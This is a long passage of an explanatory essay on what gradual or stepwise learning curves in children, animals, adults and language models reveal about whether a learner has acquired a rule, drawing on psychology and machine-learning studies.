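# What a gradual accuracy curve shows about whether a model has learned a rule

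## Rules, accuracy curves and the inference in question

A learning curve plots how well a learner performs a task against how much learning it has done. Psychologists draw these curves for children and adults, and machine-learning researchers draw them for artificial neural networks. Many of the curves rise slowly. Researchers who study children's language have long disputed whether a slow rise is evidence that the learner never picked up a general rule, and the same question comes up when people judge what an AI model can do.

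Suppose a developer saves copies of a language model, called checkpoints, at three points in its training and tests each one on adding pairs of twenty-digit numbers that were not in its training data. An answer counts only if the whole sum is correct. The first checkpoint gets 10% of the sums right, the second 30%, and the third 60%. Two observers accept these scores but disagree about what they show. One concludes that the model doesn't have the rule for addition. She argues that a model with the rule would be right nearly every time, so the scores must be rising because the model has picked up more tricks that each work for some sums. Her colleague thinks the model may have had the rule since the first checkpoint and become better at using it.

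### What a rule is, and what the curve plots

Here, a rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every case of a given kind, including cases the learner has never seen. Column addition with carrying is an example. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu et al., 2025) defines rules in nearly the same way, as general algorithms that apply consistently to every valid input. "Strategy" is a broader term for any way of getting an answer on a given trial, such as counting on fingers, recalling an earlier answer, guessing, or applying a rule.

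Since other strategies can also produce right answers, researchers test models on items held out of training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains why, using a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) from 60% of all possible pairs of numbers. If the network had only stored those pairs, as in a lookup table, it would have no particular reason to get the remaining pairs right. If it had found the rule, it should do equally well on every pair because it would work each one out in the same way. Accuracy on the held-out pairs should therefore be near chance for a lookup table and near 100% for the rule. A score of 30% or 60% on a task where guessing gets almost nothing fits neither prediction, and the two observers disagree about how to interpret it.

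An accuracy curve plots the share of correct answers against a measure such as practice or training, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. A curve over practice follows people as they work through trials or children as they get older, and the published line is often an average over many people. In a curve over training, each point is the same network at a later moment. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives examples for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. On nine-digit addition, accuracy on test sums climbed smoothly to nearly perfect. On three-digit addition, with one common training method, accuracy jumped under one random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its data) and stayed at chance under another.

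Each point on a curve of accuracy against model size is usually a different network from a separate training run, so the curve doesn't track one network as it learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks from hundreds of random seeds on an addition task and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. A curve drawn through one run per size may therefore jump or rise gradually, depending on the seeds.

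### The inference, step by step

The first observer's reasoning, laid out in full, goes like this:

1. A learner either holds a rule or lacks it.
2. A learner that holds the rule applies it on every trial.
3. A learner that applies the rule answers correctly.
4. So when a learner acquires the rule, its accuracy must jump to nearly 100%.
5. A smooth curve contains no such jump, so a learner with a smooth curve has not acquired the rule.

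In 1973, the psychologist Roger Brown reviewed records of young children's speech and noticed that for a long period children supply a required word ending on some occasions and omit it on others. He thought this was hard to reconcile with the idea that grammar consists of rules, since rules either apply or they don't. "One would expect rule acquisition to be sudden," he wrote. McClelland and Patterson quote this passage with approval in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* and use the expectation to test two theories of how children learn the English past tense. On their account, symbolic rules should be acquired suddenly, while a neural network that adjusts its connections bit by bit should improve gradually. Their main opponent, Steven Pinker, who had described the child's discovery of the rule as an "epiphany", accepted this test. Both sides assumed that a rule would be acquired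 suddenly, and they disagreed about whether the records showed that.

McClelland and Patterson were arguing against rules as Pinker conceived them, which are discrete, indifferent to the verb's sound or meaning, and acquired suddenly. A gradual curve is evidence against rules of that kind, but not necessarily against every procedure that works for all cases.

The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle is another explicit version of the all-or-none idea. It holds that a learner can fully learn and generalise a rule from N examples if no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions, and can otherwise only memorise. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, describe an experiment in which 14-month-old infants heard 16 sentences, for which the formula gives a limit of 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned a word-order rule when five sentences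 broke it but not when six did. Friedman and colleagues then trained many copies of a small language model on a similar rule. In the six comparisons where the model learned anything, accuracy showed no significant jump at the threshold and was often high where the theory predicts failure. Accuracy here is plotted against the share of exceptions, so the result doesn't show how a rule develops over time. But it suggests that the first premise is a hypothesis about particular learners, which may be true of infants and false of a network.

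The argument can be tempting when applied to language models even if nobody has written out all five steps. One can also accept its first premise and reject its conclusion. Zhao and colleagues hold that each model firmly knows or does not know a given concept, which is the first premise almost word for word, but they still expect smooth curves in the average over many runs.

### Having the rule, using it and getting the sum right

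The argument runs together three things that can come apart. Acquisition is the point from which a learner can apply the rule at all. Use is the share of trials on which it does. Execution is a matter of carrying the rule out without a slip once the learner has started on it. Write *u* for the share of trials on which the learner uses the rule, *e* for the share of those trials that come out right, and *g* for its success rate on the remaining trials, where it does something else. Then

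accuracy = *u* × *e* + (1 − *u*) × *g*

The 60% checkpoint could be a model that uses the rule on 60% of sums, applies it without error, and gets the other sums wrong. It could equally be a model that always uses the rule but makes mistakes on 40% of sums, or one that has no rule and gets 60% of sums right with shortcuts. Premises 2 and 3 amount to the claim that *u* and *e* both go to 1 when the model acquires the rule.

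Setting *u* to 1 is a strong assumption. Children often keep using an old strategy after they have shown that they can use a better one, and AI models vary from one attempt to the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that solves six tasks every time and the other four never has a pass rate of 60%. Another model solves nine of the ten tasks at least once, but none of them on all four attempts. It would also have a pass rate of 60% if 24 of its 40 attempts succeeded, even though it can solve three more tasks than the first model. Reading the pass rate as a measure of what a model can do therefore tacitly assumes premise 2.

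Execution errors put premise 3 in doubt, and their effect is large for long sums. Suppose the model uses correct column addition on every sum at all three checkpoints, but occasionally makes an error in a column, independently of the other columns. It gets a twenty-digit sum right only if it gets all twenty columns right. With 89% reliability per column, it gets 0.89^20, or about 10%, of its sums right. At 94% it gets 29%, and at 97.5% it gets 60%. These results are close to the developer's curve, even though the model had the rule at all three checkpoints.

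Slips in applying a rule can't explain every pattern of accuracy. Yan and colleagues accept that a model with the right algorithm may do worse on longer numbers, since there are more places to go wrong. But it should not do *better* on longer ones. If accuracy falls and then recovers as the numbers grow, shortcuts tied to particular lengths are a better explanation than accumulating slips.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because a rule was defined as a procedure that works for every case. But under that definition, the premise no longer supports a jump in accuracy. A learner might add correctly except when a carry has to pass through three consecutive columns whose digits each sum to nine. Fewer than 1% of random twenty-digit sums contain such a carry, so this learner scores above 99% without, strictly speaking, having the rule. When it learns to handle these carries, its accuracy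 rises by less than one percentage point. Step 4 depends on the unstated assumption that a learner does badly until it acquires the rule, but a learner that assembles the rule piece by piece can do well before then.

### Whether a jump proves a rule

People also reason in the other direction, from a sudden rise in accuracy to the presence of a rule. *Comparing methods of category learning* tested 60 university students on sorting pictures into groups and called their rapid transitions from poor to accurate performance "indicative of rule use". In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) studied people learning to sort striped patterns by a simple rule. When they lined up each person's record at the moment of success, accuracy went from about 56% before it to 97% after it, with nearly all of the rise between two successive blocks of six trials. The gradual-learning models they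 examined could not reproduce the leap, and Smith and Ell took this as a sign that people discover rules by a separate process.

This mirror inference, from a jump to a rule, needs its own test because it does not follow from the five steps. They imply that learning a rule produces a jump, but other things produce jumps too. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly reset part of a small language model in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, some versions scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or above, where 25% is the score expected from random guessing. Much of that gap comes from learning to reply in the multiple-choice format. A jump from 0% to 25% on such a test is real, but it has nothing to do with the subject matter of the questions.

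The scoring method can also produce a jump in accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes how language models' skill at three-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size when only perfect answers counted, but improved gradually when researchers gave credit for each correct digit. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object more generally that outward behaviour can't establish that a network has reorganised internally. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds its last component, and an onlooker can learn little about how the program works from the resulting jump in performance. They add that a new internal organisation can also develop without any abrupt change.

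The mirror inference, from a steep curve to a rule, is stronger where researchers have some independent evidence of the learner's strategy. Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, gave 44 people two tasks, one that a rule could solve and one that required memorising each item, and told them which approach to take in each. The average curves for the two tasks were nearly identical, but individuals went from guessing to a solution in about 5 trials on the rule task and about 28 on the memory task. Eye-tracking was consistent with this difference, since people who had solved the rule task stopped looking at the feature that didn't matter. This is good evidence that searching for a rule tends to produce a steep individual curve. Inferring a rule from a steep curve also requires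 knowing how often learners without a rule produce steep curves, which is much harder to find out for a language model.

### Three states behind the same rising curve

The two observers could be looking at a model in any of three states. The difference matters to a developer that has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability, because it would want to know how accuracy will change from 30%.

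The model may have no rule and not be learning one. It may be picking up more shortcuts as it trains, each of which works on some sums, so that its score rises as the shortcuts cover more of them. The score alone can't rule this out, even on sums the model has never seen, because a shortcut can work on those too. A better test uses sums the shortcuts don't cover, such as those with longer numbers or unfamiliar notation, where the shortcuts should fail and the rule should still work.

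Another possibility is that the model has learned the rule but seldom uses it. Repeated attempts can provide evidence of this. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) runs AI agents three times on each task and reports the share of tasks with at least one success, which it calls the capability ceiling, and the share with three successes, the reliability floor. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each sum, independently on each attempt, the ceiling is about 94% and the floor about 22%. If it always solves the same 60% of sums and never the others, both figures are 60%. A high ceiling does not prove that the model has learned a rule, since answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss gives at least one success in three tries 87.5% of the time. Lucky guesses are not a concern with twenty-digit sums, but an unreliable shortcut could still produce a high ceiling.

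In the remaining state, the rule is still forming. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes transformers that fitted their training problems almost perfectly early on. When those problems contained few different integers, accuracy on held-out problems then rose slowly over tens of thousands of training steps. A network tested during that rise might not have the rule yet but could still learn it with more training.

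A network can also learn a rule and memorise examples at the same time. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) measured a network's accuracy on rule-governed training items, its accuracy on new items, where memorising can't help, and how well it fitted random strings, where only memorising can. During the early rise, the first figure was roughly the sum of the other two, as one would expect if the network was doing both at once. A model can also learn a broad distinction before the finer ones, the reverse of the order the shortcut story suggests. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked which nouns a small version of the language model GPT-2 predicted after verbs of giving and verbs of motion, across 450 checkpoints. They avoided accuracy as a marker of when learning starts, partly because it can dip before it rises, and measured how far the model's predictions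 for different verbs diverged. The two classes of verb separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. The broad distinction peaked by step 3,000, while differences between individual verbs kept growing until training ended at step 400,000.

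## How sudden learning can produce a smooth curve

The formula accuracy = *u* × *e* + (1 − *u*) × *g* divides a learner's trials into those on which it uses the rule and all the others. Many learners have more than two ways of getting an answer, and the formula extends to any number of them. Write *w*ₛ(*t*) for the share of trials on which the learner uses strategy *s* at time *t*, and *a*ₛ(*t*) for the accuracy of that strategy at that time. Then

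accuracy(*t*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*t*) × *a*ₛ(*t*)

where the shares add up to 1. A child who counts on 60% of trials and gets half of those right, recalls an answer on 30% and gets four-fifths of those right, and guesses wrongly on the remaining 10% has an accuracy of 0.30 + 0.24 + 0, or 54%. She can improve by recalling more often or by counting more carefully. An accuracy curve supplies only the total at each moment, and many combinations of shares and accuracies add up to the same total.

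### Three pupils with the same scores

Imagine three pupils who practise the same ten sums for ten weeks. Every sum needs a carry, as 47 + 38 does. At the end of each week their teacher asks them each sum ten times, in mixed order, and doesn't say which answers were right. All three get about 10% right in the first week, 20% in the second, 50% in the fifth and 100% in the tenth.

Anna memorises one sum a week. She always gets a sum wrong until she has memorised it, and always gets it right after that. Ben learned how to carry before the first test but often doesn't bother. In week five he carries in half the trials, regardless of the sum. In the other half he adds each column and drops the carry, so he gets 75 for 47 + 38. Clara is memorising the answers too, but her memory for all ten strengthens together. In week five, she has a 50% chance of recalling the answer each time she tries.

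In the formula, Anna's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, because she recalls the answer on half the trials and has no basis for answering the rest. Ben's score has the same terms, but he uses carrying instead of recall. Clara uses one strategy on every trial and it works half the time, so her score is 1 × 0.5.

The teacher can pick out Anna by looking at the scores for each sum. In week five Anna gets five of the sums right all ten times and the other five wrong all ten times. Ben and Clara get each sum right about five times out of ten. Their scores will vary a little by chance, but around nine sums in ten should have between three and seven right answers, and the chance of zero or ten on any given sum is only 1 in 512. This method works only because the teacher repeats each sum. If she asked each one once, all three pupils would get about five right and she could not tell them apart.

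We can tell Ben from Clara by their mistakes, but not by their scores on each sum. Ben's wrong answers are all ten too low, while Clara's vary and are sometimes the right answers to other sums on the list. Solution times also help. If carrying takes Ben longer than dropping the carry, his times fall into two groups. Over the weeks, the slower group grows, though the times within each group may hardly change. Clara's times form a single group and gradually get shorter.

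| Pupil | Scores per sum, week five | Wrong answers | Solution times | New sums with a carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Five at 10/10, five at 0/10 | Only on sums she hasn't memorised | Fast on memorised sums | Nearly all wrong |
| Ben | About 5/10 on each | Ten too low | Two groups | About half right |
| Clara | About 5/10 on each | Varied | One group, getting faster | Nearly all wrong |

Anna learned each of the ten sums all at once, but she has no rule for addition. Ben has known the rule since before the first test, and his curve is smooth. In the table, only the new sums directly test whether someone has the rule. Scores for each sum can mislead on their own, because Ben would produce Anna's pattern if he always carried on five of the sums and never on the other five.

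Psychologists have long used a version of the repeated test. William Estes, who worked on mathematical theories of learning, gave people one chance to study a pair of items, then tested them on it twice without further study. In one experiment, people learned to match eight groups of three consonants with the digits 1 to 8. If learning is all-or-none, a pair that someone misses on the first test was never stored, so they should miss it again on the second, apart from lucky guesses. If every pair is half-learned, people should get half of the pairs they missed right on the second test.

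The two predictions are far apart, but the result is hard to interpret. *The repetition of errors in recall* confirms that a correct first answer makes a correct second answer more likely, and proposes that retrieving an answer puts another copy of it into memory. If so, the first test changes what the second one measures. Differences in difficulty between pairs also complicate the interpretation. Suppose half the pairs have a 90% chance of recall on any test and the other half have a 10% chance. Of the pairs that fail on the first test, only 18% will be recalled on the second. That is close to the all-or-none pattern, even though every pair has some intermediate strength.

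### Averages over many learners

Most published learning curves average over people or animals, which can also hide sudden steps. If one learner switches from always wrong to always right at trial 10 and another does so at trial 30, their average accuracy is 0% up to trial 10, 50% between the two switches and 100% afterwards. A learner who switched at the average point, trial 20, would have a single step there, where the average curve is flat. With a hundred learners whose switches are spread evenly over a hundred trials, the average rises in a straight line. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, gives the general principle that the mean of several functions is generally not the function of the mean.

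Estes explained in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that many different sets of individual curves can give the same average, so the average alone doesn't determine the individual curves. He still thought group curves could be used to test theories about individuals, because such a theory also predicts what the average should look like, and a mismatch counts against it.

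Fruit-fly larvae provide a case where the mathematics is simple. *Switch-like and persistent memory formation in individual Drosophila larvae* considers what would happen if training had no effect on a larva until the moment it learned. Every larva that has not yet learned would then have the same chance, ρ, of learning in the next training cycle, however many cycles it had already been through. If *n*(0) larvae start out untrained, the number still untrained after *i* cycles is

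*n*(*i*) = (1 − ρ)^*i* × *n*(0)

With ρ = 0.2, 20% of the larvae have learned after one cycle, 36% after two, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The group curve rises quickly at first and then levels off, with no step.

A standard theory of gradual learning gives the same numbers. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn that one event predicts another, each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between what the animal expects and what happens. If the fraction is 0.2 and there is only one signal to learn about, the strength of the association after *i* trials is 1 − 0.8^*i* of its maximum, which is 20%, 36%, 67% and 89% after one, two, five and ten trials. A group score of 89% could therefore mean that 89 larvae in 100 have learned completely and 11 have learned nothing, or that every larva has an association at 89% of full strength.

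Experimenters can tell these cases apart by following individuals. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* examines the common finding that bees trained three times remember better a day later than bees trained once. Extra training might strengthen each bee's memory, or it might only raise the share of bees that have learned at all. Some bees began to respond after the first of four training trials and kept responding. Their memory a day later could be indistinguishable from that left by a single trial, so the additional trials seem to have added little, at least for those bees.

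Averaging can also distort curves when every individual learns gradually. Suppose one person's error rate halves with each trial and another's falls by a tenth. Each improves at a constant relative pace, but their average error rate falls by 30% on the first trial and by only about 10% on the eleventh, because by then the slower learner makes nearly all the remaining errors. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations in which averages of this kind tended towards a power function, a curve whose relative pace of improvement keeps slowing. This slowing can appear in an average even if no individual slows down in this way, though psychologists had taken it for a basic law of practice. The textbook chapter *Combining information from multiple participants* warns that even "benign" differences between people, or between the items in an experiment, can mislead in this way.

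### Looking for the step in a single record

If averaging across learners removes steps, researchers can look at one learner at a time, but they then need a way to decide whether a jagged record contains a real step.

One way to distinguish sudden from gradual learning is to look at accuracy before each learner's last error. An all-or-none learner should guess with constant accuracy until it learns, while a gradual learner should already be improving. A jump after the last error is not evidence of sudden learning, because accuracy from then on is 100% by definition. *A fundamental property of all or none models* applied four tests of this idea to seven experiments, including children learning concepts, adults learning pairs of items and rats learning a maze. The results substantially supported the all-or-none model. However, when the analysis divided each learner's record before the last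 error into equal fractions to align fast and slow learners, accuracy in some experiments was not constant, so some of those learners may have been improving before they mastered the task.

*The Learning Curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) re-analysed records from several kinds of animal experiment, including eye-blink conditioning in rabbits and key-pecking in pigeons. The pigeons saw a key light up shortly before food arrived, and eventually began to peck it. Averaged over the group, pecking increased gradually.

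To find changes in a single bird's record, the method plots the running total of the bird's pecks after each trial. The slope of this plot is the bird's rate of pecking. Suppose a bird makes no pecks for 40 trials and then five on each of the next 20, for a total of 100. A straight line from the start of the record to the end would pass through about 67 pecks at trial 40, where the real total is still zero. The record is furthest from the straight line at this point, so trial 40 is the candidate for a change. A statistical test then compares the rates before and after it. If the difference is too large to explain by chance, the method marks a change point and starts again from there. The researcher chooses how strict the test is, and a more lenient test finds more changes.

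In several of the experiments, individual records contained an abrupt, step-like rise. The rises came at different times in different animals, so the group curves were smooth. Glautier notes that responses also fluctuated from trial to trial, sometimes even after an animal seemed to have reached its final level. This is a reason not to treat an animal's response rate as a direct measure of what it has learned. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, call the evidence against smooth individual curves strong but caution that it may not extend beyond animal conditioning.

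Researchers can easily find steps that aren't there, especially in short records. Suppose a learner's accuracy stays at 50% and a researcher scores it in blocks of four trials. The chance that one block comes out at 25% or lower and the next at 75% or higher is nearly 10%. A record of ten blocks contains nine neighbouring pairs, so on average it will have almost one such jump even though the learner's accuracy hasn't changed. With 40 trials in each block, the chance for any one pair falls to about one in a million.

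Donner and Hardy therefore wanted many long records. They took 25,280 individual curves of 500 scores each from Lumosity, a commercial website of brain-training games. On three of the four tasks, a score depended on how many correct answers the player gave in 45 seconds. On the fourth, players listed as many words as they could from a given beginning. The average curve for each task was almost perfectly smooth, and a single power function accounted for more than 99% of its variation. Donner and Hardy then tested whether each person's record was better described by one power function or by several in succession, each covering at least 50 scores.

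Donner and Hardy first tested their methods on simulated records, where they knew the right answer. One common statistical criterion split 52% of the truly smooth records into pieces. A more conservative criterion split none of them but missed the breaks in 48% of the records that had breaks. The procedure they chose wrongly split 18% of the smooth records and missed the breaks in 22% of the records that had them.

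The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports that, in the real data, one smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the task. Since the procedure misses 22% of records with breaks, this is roughly what we would expect if almost everybody had at least one. But the procedure's error rates come from simulations in which the noise on each score was independent of the noise on the next. A player who is tired for a week or changes to a new computer has a run of unusual scores, which could look like a new piece. Donner and Hardy removed outliers. They also considered whether several people might have shared an account or whether players had forgotten skills between sessions, but concluded that neither could easily explain why later pieces tended to reach higher levels than earlier ones.

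The breaks also differ from the sudden rise that the argument about rules predicts, because performance fell at 78% of them. The new curve then overtook the old one within 50 rounds of the game in more than 80% of cases. Donner and Hardy interpret this as players taking up a better strategy that needed some practice. One would expect this pattern if they had, but there was no direct record of anyone's strategy. After allowing for measurement noise, a single power function explained 86% of the variation in individual scores, and a series of power functions with breaks between them explained 91%. These players seem to have improved gradually within a strategy and changed strategy now and then.

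### Jagged records from gradual learning

Glautier accepts that models predicting smooth learning curves, such as the Rescorla–Wagner model, describe individuals badly. But he doesn't think the jagged curves of individuals show that people learn by finding rules or crossing thresholds. A gradual process could also produce a jagged curve if it responded to more of the learner's surroundings than the experimenter had taken into account.

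In his experiments, people saw a series of playing cards and rated how likely each was to win, from 0 to 10. A card's colour predicted the result for some people, and its symbol did for others. Some participants seemed to find the answer at once, others approached it slowly, and many kept changing their ratings after they had apparently learned. The Rescorla–Wagner model did worst with the fastest learners, because its predictions were still climbing after their ratings had levelled off.

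Glautier's alternative keeps the same gradual learning rule but assumes that people also remember the previous card and its result, and learn about those as if they were part of the current trial. Because the cards came in random order, these memories push the ratings up and down in a way that looks like noise. The extended model had a smaller error for 43 of 61 people in one data set and 89 of 144 in the other, and it no longer had special difficulty with fast learners. So people whose ratings rise quickly or unsteadily could still be learning gradually.

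The improvement was small. The typical error fell from 2.82 to 2.65 points on the 11-point scale in one data set and from 2.60 to 2.43 in the other, which still leaves a large gap between the model and the ratings. The extended model has two more adjustable settings, and more settings usually improve the fit to data already in hand. With both set to zero, it is the same as the Rescorla–Wagner model, so a perfect search for the best settings would never find a worse fit. For some people the fit did get worse, which suggests that the search missed better solutions. Glautier calls the model far from complete and proposes new experiments to test it. For instance, it predicts that people should learn faster when winning and losing cards alternate than when they come in random order.

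His results make it risky to infer a sudden process from the shape of one person's record, just as averaging makes it risky to infer a gradual process from the shape of a group's record. In both cases the researcher needs other evidence of what the learner was doing on each trial.

### Averages inside one learner

Experiments on mental arithmetic provide that kind of evidence. In three of them, adults repeatedly solved the same problems, such as 45 × 27 or problems using an invented operation of similar difficulty. Before each answer, they had 850 milliseconds to say whether they would retrieve it from memory or calculate it. They then had about a second to respond if they chose retrieval and up to 18 seconds if they chose calculation. This gave the experimenters a record of the strategy and solution time on every trial.

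When solution times were averaged over people, a single power function fitted them almost perfectly, and separate functions for retrieval and calculation did no better. The averages alone gave no reason to suspect two strategies. But researchers also compared the single function with separate functions in 46 sets of individual data, all from people who had used each strategy on at least 30% of trials. The separate functions predicted solution times better in every set. The single function explained additional variation in only one set, where it added 2%.

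Part of this success is unsurprising, since knowing whether a person chose retrieval or calculation is bound to help predict the time when retrieval is much faster. The rates of improvement for the two strategies did not differ significantly. The result establishes that the smooth overall speed-up combined faster performance within each strategy with a growing share of trials that used the faster one.

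People switched between calculating and retrieving an average of two or three times per problem. When they switched more than once, the stretch between the first switch and the last covered 42% to 52% of all the trials on that problem. Someone who retrieved the answer to 45 × 27 on one trial might well calculate it on the next. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler found similar mixtures in children's arithmetic.

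A fourth data set provides a check because the experimenters controlled the change of strategy. One man, G.G., did more than 600 sessions of mental multiplication. After session 500 he learned a more efficient method that applied only to problems with a two-digit multiplier. At first he was slower with it than with the old method, much like the Lumosity players after a break. Using a separate curve for each strategy improved the fit in all eight conditions where the new method applied, but made no significant difference in six of the ten where it didn't. This suggests that the improvement didn't come only from the added flexibility of separate curves. The gains in fit were small, though, between 0.4% and 6% of the variation.

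Language models offer a version of the same problem on a much larger scale. Developers follow training with a measure called loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Averaged over a large body of text, loss falls along a very smooth curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and recorded its loss separately for individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a particular context. For a typical token, loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. They described each record with an S-shaped curve:

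loss(*t*) = final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))]

Here σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, τ is the moment when the token is halfway through its drop, and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. When Wang and colleagues lined up the tokens by τ, the drops looked much alike and differed mainly in when they happened. Many drops came early, and progressively fewer came later. The researchers reproduced the slope of the smooth overall curve by combining this spread of times with one typical drop. The overall loss therefore falls at a rate that depends on how many tokens are in the middle of their drop at that moment.

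The drop for a given token tended to come at about the same time in separate training runs with different random seeds, so the timing isn't just noise. The pattern also appeared when the amount of training data or the size of the model varied, in more than a hundred further runs with models of up to six billion parameters. But a drop across model sizes is only a difference between separate networks.

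Two features of the method limit what it can establish about sudden learning. First, it fits an S-shaped curve to every token, which gives each one a single main drop even if its real history was more complicated. The curve can be steep or shallow, so fitting one doesn't show that the drop was sudden. Wang and colleagues say that they use the curve as a convenient way to find the main drop and don't claim that it is exact. Second, a token is one word in one place, and a model may learn to predict it through a grammatical rule, a fact or a common phrase. Learning to predict a token can therefore be compared to Anna memorising a list of sums as well as to Ben learning to carry.

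Even the record of a single item can be an average. To get the tens digit of 47 + 38 right, a learner must be able to add 4 and 3 and carry the 1. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such component skills in a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss for each digit of the answer every 20 training steps and grouped digits whose loss fell in a similar way. The groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as the thousands digit, and none corresponded to carrying. The group richest in digits that needed a carry had only 51% of them.

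Kangaslahti and colleagues then divided up the loss by direction. Training moves a network's parameters in many directions at once, and their method estimates how much movement in each direction changed the loss for each digit. When they grouped the digits by how their loss changed along a single direction, one direction produced a group in which 90% of the digits needed a carry, and the highest share in any group was 97%. Some of the changes along these directions were abrupt and came after the ordinary loss curve had flattened.

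The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it forms groups separately for dozens of directions and so has many more chances to produce a nearly pure group. However, the group with 90% came from one of the first two directions examined, so it didn't result from a long search. Both networks in the study were small, and the method needs very frequent checkpoints, which would take substantial resources for a large model. Still, the study gives an example of a network learning part of a procedure fairly abruptly while the loss on the digits that needed it declined smoothly.

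### Do people who learn in steps have the rule?

A smooth curve can therefore conceal sudden changes. Even when a researcher recovers an individual's curve, its shape may not show whether that individual has learned a rule. Rana, Schriefers and Lemhöfer (2025) tested whether it does in *Learning Trajectories and Generalization*, a study of people learning Icelandic grammar.

The data came from a Dutch project on how children and adults learn a new grammar. The learners had to work out how Icelandic phrases change with gender, number and case, without having the rules explained. The project's protocol, *A comprehensive multi-method neuroimaging approach to disentangle developmental effects and individual differences*, describes an introductory training in which they matched phrases with pictures in three blocks, each with 44 practice trials and then 16 test trials. They also trained at home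 for five days. The words had close relatives in Dutch, and *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds* reports that the learners practised them in a memory game until they had a perfect score. This made it less likely that trouble with the words would be mistaken for trouble with the grammar.

Rana and colleagues used the learners' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical, collected over several sessions. They used a statistical model to classify each person's record as stepwise or gradual. They also compared each person's accuracy on sentences from the training with their accuracy on new ones. If a step shows that someone has learned a rule, the stepwise learners should have done equally well on both, because a rule applies to a new sentence as easily as to an old one. The gradual learners, who on this theory were relying on similarity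 to sentences they had already seen, should have done better on the old ones.

People differed in the shape of their learning curves and in how well they applied the grammar to new sentences, but the two differences were unrelated. This counts directly against inferring from a smooth curve that someone has not learned a rule, and equally against inferring from a sudden jump that they have.

How much this result counts depends on how well the two measures work for individuals. The simulations with Lumosity-like records suggest that the model can easily put people in the wrong group. If it did so often, the errors could have hidden a real connection. The difference between old and new sentences is also an imperfect sign that someone has learned a rule. A new Icelandic phrase may be so similar to a familiar one that people can get it right without knowing the rule, and a person who knows the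 rule may still answer faster and more reliably when the sentence is familiar. Rana and colleagues call for further work on whether either type of curve occurs only with one type of learning. A more decisive experiment would record how people arrived at each answer while they were still learning, so that researchers could compare the shape of the curve with the strategy behind it trial by trial.

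## Children observed problem by problem

Developmental psychologists call this kind of experiment the microgenetic method. Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, define it by three features: researchers observe individual children throughout the period of a change, observe them often relative to how fast they are changing, and analyse each trial closely to infer what process produced the change. If a child takes two weeks to move from one way of adding to another, short daily tests can record the change as it happens, while tests at ages five and six would only show that it had happened.

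Much research on children's thinking has compared age groups, which encourages researchers to describe children of each age as using one strategy. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) gives the example of addition. Psychologists used to say that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, and that children beyond third grade remember the answers. That description makes a child's progress look like a switch from one method to another.

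### Identifying the strategy on each trial

A child who answers 3 + 6 might have counted to nine on her fingers, counted up from six, remembered the answer or guessed. Researchers usually film her and ask her right afterwards how she got it. The film shows whether her fingers or lips moved, and her account helps identify what she did silently. Researchers can check both against her solution times, because counting takes longer when there is more to count.

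Children's accounts of how they solved a problem sometimes differ from what the film shows. In one of Siegler's studies, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. A researcher relying only on the children's reports would have recorded the wrong strategy on those trials.

Gestures can also reveal a strategy that a child doesn't mention. In *How Children Change Their Minds*, Alibali (1999) describes how a child might explain her answer of 12 to the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. She says that she added the numbers before the equals sign, but she points to all four numbers as she speaks. Alibali took this as a sign that the child was considering two strategies at once. One person coded the speech without the picture, and another coded the gestures without the sound. When a second coder went over a sample, the two agreed on 90% of the spoken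 strategies and 83% of the gestured ones. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, though two coders can agree on a strategy that the child didn't use.

### An average that fitted the wrong account

In the 1970s and 1980s, many psychologists thought that first and second graders always added by counting on, which means starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If each count takes about the same time, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America found this pattern in individual children as well as groups.

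In 1987 Siegler timed young children doing sums and asked how they had solved them. When he averaged all the trials, the times fell on a straight line, as before. But the children reported counting on in only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children described at least three.

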